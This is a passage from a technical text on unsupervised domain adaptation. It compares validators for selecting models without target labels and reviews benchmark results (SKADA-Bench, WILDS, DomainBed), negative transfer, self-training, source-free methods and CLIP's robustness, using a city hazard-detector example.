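Importance-weighted validation multiplies the loss on each held-out source example by that example's importance weight. With weights of 1/3 for day and 7 for night, the estimated error is 14.6% for version A and 8.2% for version B, so the method correctly selects B. It assumes covariate shift and a source distribution that covers the target, and its estimates are noisy when a few examples have most of the total weight.

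Deep embedded validation (DEV), which You and colleagues introduced, estimates the weights from the network's features instead of the raw images. It also reduces the noise by using the fact that true importance weights average 1 over the source. If $\overline{w\ell}$ is the average weighted loss in the sample and $\overline{w}$ the average weight, the estimate is

$$\overline{w\ell} + \eta\,(\overline{w} - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(w\ell, w)}{\text{Var}(w)}.$$

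Suppose that 1,000 held-out source images happen to include 120 night images instead of the expected 100. The average weight is then 1.13, and the weighted error of version A is 17.4% instead of the true 14.6%. With $\eta$ = −0.209, the correction subtracts 2.8 points and recovers the true error. In general, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the weighted losses and the weights.

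Kaichao You and colleagues describe the DEV estimate as unbiased, but that requires covariate shift to hold for the features, and alignment can break it. In Zhao and colleagues' example, where alignment reversed every label, the feature distributions match perfectly, so all the weights are 1. DEV therefore estimates the target error as 0%, the same as the source error, although the classifier is wrong on the entire target.

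DEV can also produce very large scores when the weights barely vary. Musgrave and colleagues therefore propose a variant, DEVN, that divides the weights by the largest one and then shifts them to average 1. This makes the correction term zero and leaves a source loss with weights between 0 and 2, so DEVN should behave much like plain source accuracy.

Circular validation adapts from source to target, predicts the target labels, and then adapts back, treating those predictions as true. The score is the share of source labels that the second adaptation recovers. This roughly doubles the training time and misses errors that cancel out. For example, when the target is the source multiplied by −3, optimal transport gets every target label wrong, but adapting back reverses the same matches and recovers every source label, so the score is 100%.

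### Validators that use only the target images

Prediction entropy measures how unsure a network is about the target. For $N$ images and predicted class probabilities $p_{ij}$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

and lower is supposed to be better. Suppose one detector gives the correct label a probability of 70% on every city image. It makes no mistakes, and its entropy is 0.61. Another detector calls every image clear with 99% confidence. It misses every hazard, but its entropy is 0.06, so this validator prefers it.

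*Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this failure with a small network. The source data were two clouds of points, one per class, and moving one cloud produced the target data. DANN aligned target points with the wrong class and confidently misclassified many of them. Its predictions had lower entropy than those of a source-only network that classified the target more accurately.

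Their alternative, soft neighbourhood density, assumes that target images with similar outputs belong to the same class. It converts the similarities $S_{ij}$ between the network's outputs for image $i$ and every other image into probabilities,

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{j'} e^{S_{ij'}/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.05$, so that only close neighbours count. The score is the average entropy of these probabilities, and here higher is better, because an image with many equally close neighbours sits in a dense group. The weakness is that one big group is denser than two. With 50 hazards and 50 clear images, a perfect detector scores $\ln 49 = 3.9$, while a detector that gives all 100 images the same output scores $\ln 99 = 4.6$. Saito and colleagues recommend watching the source loss to catch such a collapse, but a network can lump all the city's images together and still do well on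 the source.

MixVal blends pairs of target images, derives a label for each blend from the network's predictions, and checks whether the network's prediction for the blend matches that label. Blends within a predicted class test whether the class forms a coherent cluster, and blends across classes test the boundary between them. This again assumes that consistent predictions are likely to be correct, but a network can make the same error consistently.

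### A million saved networks

Musgrave and colleagues tested validators on 1,000,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. They ran ten adaptation algorithms with 100 random settings each on 31 transfers. They measured how well each validator's ranking of the checkpoints matched the ranking by true target accuracy. Checkpoints with high scores or high accuracy counted for more, because developers deploy only the top-ranked one. The table gives this correlation for the best version of each validator, averaged over the 18 transfers in Office-31 and Office-Home, on a scale from −100 to 100.

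| Validator | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Accuracy on held-out source images | 86.7 |
| DEVN | Source loss with flattened weights | 81.2 |
| ClassAMI | Match between feature clusters and predicted classes | 75.9 |
| BNM | Whether predictions are both confident and varied | 60.6 |
| Entropy | Confidence of predictions | 47.0 |
| DEV | Source loss with feature weights | 30.1 |
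| ClassSS | Compactness of feature clusters | 13.6 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Density of groups of similar outputs | −74.6 |

The last result is surprising, because Saito and colleagues had found their method close to the best possible selection in 80% of cases. The range of settings may explain the difference. Saito and colleagues chose among a handful of sensible values, whereas the random search covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and so probably produced many collapsed networks, which score highly on this measure.

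Selecting by source accuracy can lose the gains from adaptation, despite its excellent results in the table. On DomainNet126, a set of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, ranking checkpoints by source accuracy put most of them in a sensible order but placed the unadapted network first. DANN averaged 50.3% when selected this way, the same as no adaptation, compared with 57.2% under oracle selection.

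The best combination was the validator ClassAMI with minimum class confusion (MCC), an algorithm that trains the network not to split its predictions between classes on target images. It averaged 68.6% accuracy over Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet126, 2.3 points below oracle selection. For the other algorithms, the best validator fell between 1.7 and 6.3 points short of oracle selection. But on the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, ClassAMI with MCC reached only 49.9%, below both source-only training (57.6%) and MCC with oracle selection (69.0%).

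*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) reports that an earlier study by Musgrave and colleagues examined the published code of many methods and found that they used very different selection rules, so their results were not comparable. The study also found that results varied a lot between validators, relative to the variation between algorithms.

Ericsson and colleagues compared 15 validators on 21 transfers. Most settings hurt performance. Only 25% of DANN checkpoints and 15% of those from maximum classifier discrepancy beat the source-only network, compared with 43% for MCC. The best validator was V-measure, another measure of agreement between clusters and predictions. MCC reached 69.7% when V-measure was used for selection, compared with 63.5% for source-only training and 72.4% for oracle selection. The leading validators also worked better on target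 images held out from adaptation, but many papers don't hold any out.

A validator can select a network much worse than the unadapted one, even when the unadapted one is among the candidates. Ericsson and colleagues included the unadapted network, which had an accuracy of 56.5%, in tests on Office-Home without access to the source data. For one algorithm, the networks selected by entropy had an average accuracy of 4.8%.

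### SKADA-Bench

Most such comparisons cover deep networks and images. The benchmark by Lalou and colleagues, revised in October 2025, concentrates on 20 shallow methods, which adapt a fixed set of features without training a deep network. The features often come from a pretrained network, so these methods can also adapt such a network with little compute. The benchmark has four simulated shifts and 51 real ones, from eight datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. Its design included three deep methods, Deep CORAL, DANN and DeepJDOT, and it also reports results for four others.

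The tuning uses nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside 20% of the source and target data for the final test and repeats this with five random splits. Within the remaining 80%, an inner loop splits the data again, trains each method with each setting, and scores the results with a validator that never sees target labels. The best setting then goes into a final round of training, and only the outer test uses the target labels. (One choice still depends on them. For each method, Lalou and colleagues report the validator that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets, so the results remain slightly optimistic.)

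Circular validation had the highest correlation with true accuracy, at 0.71, followed by importance weighting at 0.56 and MixVal at 0.34. Entropy, DEV and soft neighbourhood density were all at 0.06 or below. Even for the two best, a score near 1 could go with an accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. The correlations also pool all the datasets, so they may partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, which don't help in choosing settings for a single dataset.

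Some methods scored up to 10 points lower when their settings were chosen without target labels than when they were chosen with them. On the simulated label shift, a method that estimates class weights with the MMD reached 93% when its settings were chosen using target labels, the same as training on the target. The same method reached 86% with a validator, one point above source-only training.

### Which methods suit which shifts

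The simulated data have two classes in two dimensions, and most methods adapt a support vector machine with a curved boundary. In the subspace shift, the domains look alike only after projection onto one direction. The table gives the percent accuracy on the target domain with realistic tuning.

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift | Subspace shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 88 | 85 | 66 | 19 |
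| Kernel mean matching | 89 | 85 | 64 | 16 |
| Class weights from the MMD | 88 | 86 | 64 | 20 |
| CORAL | 74 | 70 | 76 | 18 |
| Linear optimal transport | 73 | 73 | 76 | 18 |
| Smoothed optimal transport | 71 | 60 | 82 | 12 |
| TCA | 52 | 47 | 51 | 62 |
| Training on target labels | 92 | 93 | 82 | 98 |

Reweighting was designed for covariate shift, but it barely helps the flexible classifier, which already fits both domains. This agrees with what Byrd and Lipton found for deep networks. With a straight boundary, source-only accuracy falls to 80%. Weights from a density estimate raise it to 88%, but weights from a domain classifier lower it to 55%, so the choice of estimator matters even under covariate shift.

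Mapping with optimal transport recovers all the performance lost to conditional shift, but it seriously hurts performance under label shift because it has to move some examples of one class onto the other.

On real data, the type of shift is unknown. The next table gives the accuracy (in percent) and average rank (lower is better) of several methods.

| Dataset | Source-only | Kernel mean matching | CORAL | Linear transport | Smoothed transport | Target labels |
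|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 65 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 64 | 89 |
| Office-Home | 56 | 54 | 57 | 57 | 58 | 80 |
| MNIST and USPS | 54 | 52 | 62 | 64 | 60 | 96 |
| Newsgroup posts | 59 | 70 | 73 | 82 | 83 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | 70 | 57 | 70 | 70 | 62 | 73 |
| Mushrooms | 72 | 74 | 72 | 76 | 75 | 100 |
| Phishing sites | 91 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 86 | 97 |
| Brain signals | 55 | 52 | 62 | 61 | 54 | 64 |
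| Average rank | 10.7 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 1.6 |

Most reweighting methods stay close to source-only training. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the source doesn't cover the target in the image datasets, in which case tuning tends to choose nearly equal weights. Kernel mean matching lost 13 points on Amazon reviews, although they call reweighting robust to negative transfer. The more flexible transport method gained 24 points on newsgroup posts but lost 8 on the reviews, where the class proportions differ.

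Linear transport and CORAL ranked best among the shallow methods. Both apply a single linear transformation to the source features so that their spread and correlations match the target's. Such a map can't send neighbouring examples to very different places, which limits the damage from a bad match. Both methods also have few settings, so a poor validator has less opportunity to cause a bad choice. Both lost at least 12 points under the simulated covariate and label shifts, but neither fell below source-only training on the real datasets.

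The deep methods had the same tuning problem. On Office-31, Deep CORAL reached 82% when tuned with target labels and 77% without them, the same as training on source data alone. MCC did best, at 83%. On brain signals, with only 288 examples per domain, DANN scored 41%, against 54% for the same network without adaptation and 61% for linear transport. The deep results come from a single outer split, so small differences mean little.

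### Agreement between models

Two papers from 2026 look for a more reliable reference than a single network's scores. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) chooses the algorithm and its settings together. For each algorithm, it takes the checkpoint that each validator ranks best. It then averages the predictions of all these checkpoints to give each target image a provisional label, and selects the checkpoint that agrees best with these labels.

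Across seven transfers between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays, this averaged 84.5%. The best single validator, DEVN, averaged 81.5%, and oracle selection averaged 90.8%. Provisional labels from all the checkpoints together gave 83.0%, so validators were not essential. Agreement works if different models make different mistakes, but models that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on the wrong answer. The main results also leave out a source-only network, so they don't show whether adapting was worthwhile.

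Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP as a second source of predictions. They rescale CLIP's confidence to match the tested network's, average the two sets of predictions, and estimate accuracy from how well the network agrees with the average. The estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, against 6.7 for the best earlier method. They are accurate enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but probably too coarse to choose between two good settings.

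### What a few labels can settle

A few hundred labelled target images would remove much of this uncertainty. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) cites recent work that labelled 300 target images for tuning. An accuracy of 80% measured on 300 images has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If two detectors give different answers on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.8 points. A sample of this size is therefore large enough to detect a 10-point loss in accuracy, but too small to confirm a 1-point gain.

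Kaichao You and colleagues object that anyone with labelled target images should train on them instead. That may well give a better detector, but the developers still need some images outside the training set to check it. They need even more if they choose the best of dozens of candidates, because its top score will be partly due to luck.

The same labels help to diagnose the shift. On the street with reflections, the reflections caused the label-shift equation to estimate the share of hazards at 20% when there were none. The developers would find no hazards in 300 labelled images, and would know not to use that equation. If the class proportions have changed and each class looks the same as before, correcting the proportions makes more sense than mapping. Mapping is a better candidate when the proportions match but the images look different, especially with few classes. If similar images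 have different labels in the city and the source, as with the puddles, the developers need to retrain on target labels. When the diagnosis remains unclear, they can quickly try linear alignment of pretrained features.

The developers should always keep the source-only network as a candidate. Validators often fail to select it when adaptation has gone wrong, so the developers should replace it only with a detector that does clearly better on the labelled city images.

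## Do the methods help on real shifts, and when do they do harm?

Suppose the city labels 300 of its images, and the developers train three detectors. The first learns only from the source images and gets 78% of new city images right. The second, a version of DANN, learns from the source images and all the city's images, labelled and unlabelled, and gets 82%. The third learns only from the 300 labelled city images and gets 85%. Adaptation gains four points over source-only training, but the city would do better still without the source data.

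Negative transfer can mean doing worse than training on target data alone, or doing worse than source-only training. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for any case where source data or knowledge lowers performance on the target, and reviews about fifty proposed remedies.

### When the source does more harm than good

A stricter definition comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Let $A(S,T)$ be the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from source data $S$ and target data $T$, and let $R_T$ be its target risk. Negative transfer occurs when

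$$R_T(A(S,T)) > R_T(A(\emptyset,T)).$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same algorithm. If the right-hand side used a better one, a weakness of the left-hand algorithm would be mistaken for harm from the source. If each side used the best possible algorithm, negative transfer could never occur, because that algorithm could always ignore the source.

To find out what causes the harm, Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the source data. They applied noise, rotations or flips to each source image with probability $\epsilon$ and, independently, gave it a random label with the same probability. They trained DANN to transfer from Amazon product photos to SLR pictures in Office-31, varying the share of target training images that were labelled. The table gives target accuracy in percent, with the "target alone" column calculated from their reported gaps.

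| Target images with labels | Target alone | Clean source | $\epsilon = 0.3$ | $\epsilon = 0.7$ | $\epsilon = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3 | 76.2 | 40.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 |
| 10% | about 51 | 78.6 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| 30% | about 79 | 80.2 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 51.3 |
| 50% | about 89 | 84.5 | 77.6 | 70.6 | 65.4 |

More corruption makes the source less useful. Target labels raise DANN's accuracy, but they raise the accuracy of training on the target alone much faster. With half of the target training images labelled, only about 125 pictures, even the clean Amazon photos do harm. With no labels, training on the target alone amounts to guessing among 31 classes, so almost any source looks helpful. Unsupervised adaptation therefore needs source-only training as its baseline.

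Corrupted labels seem to do more harm than corrupted images. For transfer between webcam and SLR pictures, which are very similar, Wang and colleagues also altered every source image but left the labels unchanged. With 30% of the target images labelled, DANN still gained 6.5 points from the source. When they corrupted both images and labels at a rate of 0.7, DANN lost 1.8 points.

The choice of algorithm matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged results over eight transfers at that same corruption rate, with at most three labelled target images per class. Using the source lowered performance by 4.4 points for ADDA and 3.0 for DANN, but barely changed it for DAN and Deep CORAL. The researchers suggest that adversarial methods do more damage when the domains shouldn't match because they match them more closely.

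The remedy is a form of importance weighting. The discriminator receives each example's features and label, and its output sets the weight of each source example in the classification loss. This raised DANN's average from 47.0% to 57.4%, but the weighting made almost no difference without labelled target images.

### Self-training

Self-training is the main rival to the four families. It uses the network's own predictions on target images as labels, called pseudo-labels, and trains on them alongside the source labels. For a target image $x_j$ with predicted probabilities $p(x_j)$, let $\hat{y}_j$ be the most probable class and $x_j'$ an altered copy of the image. A typical loss is

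$$L = L_{\text{source}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_k p_k(x_j) \ge \tau\big]\,\big(-\log p_{\hat{y}_j}(x_j')\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ drops images on which the network's confidence is below the threshold $\tau$.

Suppose the hazard detector is confident about 600 of 1,000 city images and gets 5% of those wrong, but gets 35% of the other 400 wrong. Its overall error is 17%, but if it keeps only its confident predictions as pseudo-labels, their error is only 5%. Training on them can teach it what city images look like, which may reduce its error on the other 400.

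Self-training with pseudo-labels works badly if the confident errors have a pattern. If a detector is 95% sure that every branch lying under a street lamp is a shadow, each of those branches gets the pseudo-label "clear", and training pushes the 95% towards 100%, with nothing in the target images to correct the error.

Methods differ in how quickly the pseudo-labels change. The simplest one, called Pseudo-Label, recomputes them for every batch. FixMatch also does this, but labels a lightly altered copy of each image and trains on a heavily altered one. Noisy Student is slower. It trains a teacher network to convergence, uses it to label the target images, trains a student on those labels, and then makes the student the next teacher. Other methods update the teacher at every step, but only slightly:

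$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

After 1,000 steps, the teacher's original weights still make up 37% of its current weights. One bad batch therefore can't change the labels much, but a teacher that updates slowly also keeps its systematic errors for longer.

### Adapting without the source data

Self-training can also work without the source data, which reweighting and alignment require in their usual form. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model Adaptation* that these data may be unavailable because a company will share a trained model but not its customers' data, or because a video collection is too large to move. Their method generates artificial images in the style of the target for chosen labels and trains the network on them, with a penalty on the squared distance from the source network's weights.

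Without source labels there is less to hold pseudo-labels in place, and their errors can build up. Several recent methods therefore take a second opinion from CLIP. A current example, from August 2026, is the method of Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*. For each target image, it combines the source network's prediction with CLIP's, giving more weight to the more confident one. With $K$ classes and prediction entropy $H$, the weights and the combined prediction are

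$$w_m \propto \log K - H(p_m), \qquad q_k \propto \prod_m p_{m,k}^{\,w_m}.$$

If the source network gives a city image a 60% probability of showing a hazard and CLIP gives it 10%, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and the combined probability is 11%. COSMO then trains both the source network and CLIP's prompts on this consensus. It recomputes the consensus as they change, and keeps it closer to its starting value for images on which the consensus is relatively certain.

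On Office-Home, the source network alone averaged 59.3%. SHOT, an older source-free method that doesn't use CLIP, reached 71.9%, and COSMO reached 86.4%. But CLIP scored 79.1% without any adaptation, which covers about half of COSMO's lead over SHOT.

The source network still contributed, because it got some answers right that CLIP got wrong. A target network trained only to imitate CLIP kept 42.8% of those answers, while COSMO kept 78.1% and still picked up 91.1% of the answers that only CLIP got right. Confidence is an imperfect guide here because, as Bo Li and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure correctness.

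### WILDS 2.0

Most of the results so far come from digits, office objects and changes of artistic style. WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts arise in practice, for example between hospitals or between wildlife cameras. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its datasets and ran more than 600 experiments.

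Sagawa and colleagues compared source-only training with CORAL, DANN, the three self-training methods above, and self-supervised pretraining. For images, they pretrained with SwAV, a contrastive method that groups unlabelled images into clusters and trains the network to put altered copies of an image in the same cluster. The network then learned the task from source labels. As in the VisDA challenge, they chose settings using labelled data from another domain, such as a hospital used for neither training nor testing.

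The table covers the three image classification datasets. For Camelyon17 (tumour detection on tissue slides), the metric is accuracy at a new hospital. For FMoW (land use in satellite images), it is accuracy in the worst region, on images from later years. For iWildCam (species recognition at new camera traps), it is macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each species and weights rare and common species equally.

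| Method | Tumour slides | Satellite images | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no data augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Source-only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Source-only, with true labels for the "unlabelled" images | not available | 58.7 | 44.0 |

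On the tumour slides, SwAV scored 92.3% on the training hospitals and nearly as high on the others. Both alignment methods scored below source-only training, CORAL by 4 points and DANN by nearly 14. Results vary a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for source-only training and 9.2 for DANN, so CORAL's loss could easily be chance, but DANN's is less likely to be.

The last row shows how much the extra images could have helped if they had been labeled. On satellite images, the labels would have added 24 points, and Noisy Student gained 3 of them. On camera traps, the labels would have added 12 points, and no method gained any.

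The methods produced no clear gains on the other five datasets. On poverty maps, where the network predicts a region's wealth from satellite images, the correlation with the true values fell from 0.49 with source-only training to 0.33 with DANN. On molecules, the score fell from 28.3 to 20.4. On online comments and product reviews, the methods did about as well as source-only training, but there was less to gain, because even true labels for the extra texts added only 2 or 3 points.

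### Why gains on sketches did not carry over

Faulty code doesn't explain these results. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on the transfer from photographs to sketches in DomainNet, a standard benchmark, and every method except CORAL beat source-only training.

One likely reason is that a photograph and a sketch of a horse have much the same outline, so the two domains have obvious features to share. At a new camera trap, the background, lighting and mix of species all change. Aligning features when class proportions differ forces errors, as the theory of failed alignment predicts.

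The camera-trap experiments also had no unlabelled images from the test cameras, only from 3,215 others. A newer experiment, described below, counts against that as an explanation, though it seemed plausible in 2021.

FixMatch, a self-training method, failed for a different reason. It did very well on sketches but lost 11 points on the tumour slides, while Noisy Student, which shares most of its components, gained nearly 5. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that changing the pseudo-labels in every batch caused the drop, but no experiment isolates this cause.

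Much of the improvement came from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. On the tumour slides, it raised source-only accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without using any unlabelled images. The alterations included random colour changes, which happened to resemble the shift because hospitals stain their slides differently. On satellite images and camera traps, augmentation added only 1 or 2 points.

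SwAV, FixMatch and Noisy Student also depend on augmentation, because they train the network to treat altered copies of an input alike. This limits where they can work. Cropping a photo of a wheat field may cut off some of the ears the network has to locate, and there is no established way to alter a molecule without changing its properties. Choosing an augmentation is another way to bring in outside knowledge about how the domains differ.

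Gains on the style benchmarks are uncertain because each benchmark has only a few transfers. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) redraws photographs in many styles and tests adaptation on 25 transfers in each of five datasets. When source and target had the same classes, this reduced the standard error by about 73% compared with existing benchmarks. The shifts are still artificial changes of style, however.

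### The same datasets in 2026

Ordinary networks still do much worse at hospitals they weren't trained on. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (September 2026) reported a network that scored 96.6% on held-out slides from its training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) finds that the shift between hospitals persists even with strong pretrained features. In one of its runs, the loss on held-out source slides was lowest at epoch 8, when the network had already overfitted to the source hospitals, so a developer who used that loss to decide when to stop training would have stopped too late.

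In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the WILDS comparison using DINOv3, a large vision transformer pretrained without labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation did substantially better than ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images but worse on camera-trap images. The adaptation methods had unlabelled images from the test cameras this time, so a lack of target images can't be the whole explanation for the failure in 2021.

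Gardès and colleagues' own method, FINO, adapts the network with metadata instead of task labels. On satellite images, it trains the features to predict the subregion and uses gradient reversal to remove information about the year. On camera traps, it removes information about the time of day. DANN tries to remove every difference between source and target, whereas FINO removes only those its developers have reason to think irrelevant. A small classifier then learns the task from labelled source images. FINO scored 53.3 on satellite images and 52.9 on camera traps, and they found it better than every other method they tested with the same network. The camera-trap score is well above the 44.0 that training with true labels gave in 2021, but FINO's network is also much stronger, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of adaptation.

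*Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, November 2026) adapts CLIP to a new camera using a few unlabelled images. A second network, trained on 212 labelled source cameras, turns the images into a low-rank update for CLIP in a single pass, without further training. On camera traps, the method scored 39.2, compared with 35.2 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model. Four images worked nearly as well as sixteen. On satellite images, it scored 46.5 in the worst region, but an earlier method that merges adapters from different source domains did better.

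Labelled source data still matter on the satellite-image and camera-trap datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP does poorly on both without fine-tuning and improves substantially when fine-tuned on source labels.

### Domains that no one has seen yet

The city may also want a detector for streets where it has not yet installed cameras. Learning from several labelled domains to work on an unseen one is called domain generalisation. Many domain generalisation methods align the source domains with each other, in the hope that the features will also suit the unseen domain.

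*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with a benchmark called DomainBed. It compared nine algorithms on seven datasets by training 45,900 networks, with 20 random settings per algorithm and test domain and three repeats of the whole study. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the algorithms under three ways of choosing the settings: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, on each training domain left out in turn, or on labeled images from the test domain.

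| Algorithm | Held-out training images | Left-out training domain | Test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, no algorithm beat source-only training by more than one point on average, however they chose the settings. Their source-only networks also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. They credit a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, so some earlier gains probably came from comparison with weak baselines. Many adaptation methods also performed poorly in SKADA-Bench, which used realistic tuning.

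The averages hide one large effect, from invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every source domain. On digits whose colour misleadingly predicts the label, it reached 70.2% accuracy when settings were chosen using test labels, compared with 58.5% for source-only training. When settings were chosen using held-out training images, both scored about 52%. The method could avoid relying on colour, but nothing in the training domains showed which settings would achieve this.

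DomainBed trains its algorithms without unlabelled images from the test domain, so it does not directly test the adaptation methods of the earlier sections. A poor result for DANN on DomainBed is weak evidence about how well DANN could perform when trained with the city's footage.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues asked the same question about networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 transfers. The table shows average accuracy in percent after training on several source domains. JAT is an adversarial method with gradient reversal. MOOSA adds extra training tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another.

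| Task | Source-only | JAT | MOOSA | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens, video and sound | 59.8 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that no specialised method is consistently best, and their results support this well. One method had the best average on kitchen videos and the worst on motor faults. They also conclude that the methods offer only marginal gains, which is too harsh given their own results. MOOSA gained 8 points on motor faults and 4 on kitchens, and its average accuracy was above source-only training for every dataset and combination of inputs in the multi-source tests. Singling out MOOSA after seeing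 the results overstates its advantage somewhat, but a consistent gain of 1 to 8 points is more than DomainBed found for any method. In most cases, the remaining gap to training on the target is much larger than these gains.

### Where adaptation clearly helps

Adaptation has a better record on graphs, as it does in segmenting driving scenes. A graph here is a set of items with links between them, such as research papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each item from its own attributes and those of its neighbours, so it can fail on a new graph if the attributes or the links differ.

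In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning* (September 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues compared methods on 16 transfers between citation networks, airports, blogs and users of the streaming site Twitch. Two alignment methods, UDA-GCN and GRADE, beat source-only training on all 16. Average macro F1 was 46.3 for source-only training, 56.7 for UDA-GCN and 57.6 for GRADE. They seem to have chosen checkpoints by the same target score they report, which would inflate all of these figures, but that alone is unlikely to explain an average lead of more than ten points and an improvement on every transfer.

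Their own method reached 67.7. On one transfer between blog networks it scored 50.9, compared with 22.0 for source-only training and 40.6 for GRADE. Alignment accounts for only part of this gain. The method averages the predictions of an aligned graph network with those of a small network that ignores the links between items and trains only on source labels. Adding the small network raised the score by about 11 points on blogs and 8 on airports, but by almost nothing on citation networks. A second prediction that doesn't depend on the links apparently helps when the links change a lot.

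Even in this favourable field, a method can help on some transfers and do harm on others. PairAlign, which corrects for changes in both the links and the class proportions, beat source-only training on all ten transfers between airports, blogs and Twitch users. It scored 6 to 15 points below source-only training on all six transfers between citation networks.

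## Does very large pretraining make adaptation unnecessary?

On Office-Home, CLIP without any adaptation beat an ordinary network that SHOT had adapted to the target. This raises the question of whether adaptation is still worth the effort once a network has learned from hundreds of millions of images.

Broad pretraining can help because the pretraining data may already include examples like the target. The hazard detector's labelled images come mostly from daytime, but a huge collection of web images includes plenty of roads at night. If the pretrained network gives a fallen branch similar features by day and by night, a head trained on labelled day images will also work after dark. The labelled images still differ from the city's footage as much as before, but the difference harms performance less, even without any adaptation to the city.

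This is consistent with the argument that unlabelled target images can't reveal the right labels, because the captions in CLIP's pretraining data add outside information about what images show. But no quantity of web images will show that this particular city counts puddles as hazards.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Better networks tend to do better everywhere, so a high score on shifted data is weak evidence of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data but loses almost three times as much. They tested 204 classifiers and found that, for ordinary networks, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on several shifted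 test sets very closely. Effective robustness is the accuracy that a network $f$ achieves beyond this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ is a straight line once both accuracies are converted to log odds, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. For the average over the usual shifted versions of ImageNet, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives

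$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.76\,\text{logit}(x) - 1.49.$$

In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted versions. If the line applies to those five, it predicts 35%, so CLIP's effective robustness was 38 points. After linear probing, CLIP scored 85.4% on ImageNet and averaged 71.8% on the shifted versions. The line predicts 46% for the higher ImageNet score, so effective robustness fell to about 25 points, although accuracy on the shifted versions fell by only 1.5 points.

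Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that had raised effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains they highlight on new test sets were only 1 or 2 points. Data size alone did not explain these gains, since two networks trained with the same 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.2 points.

### Why CLIP did better

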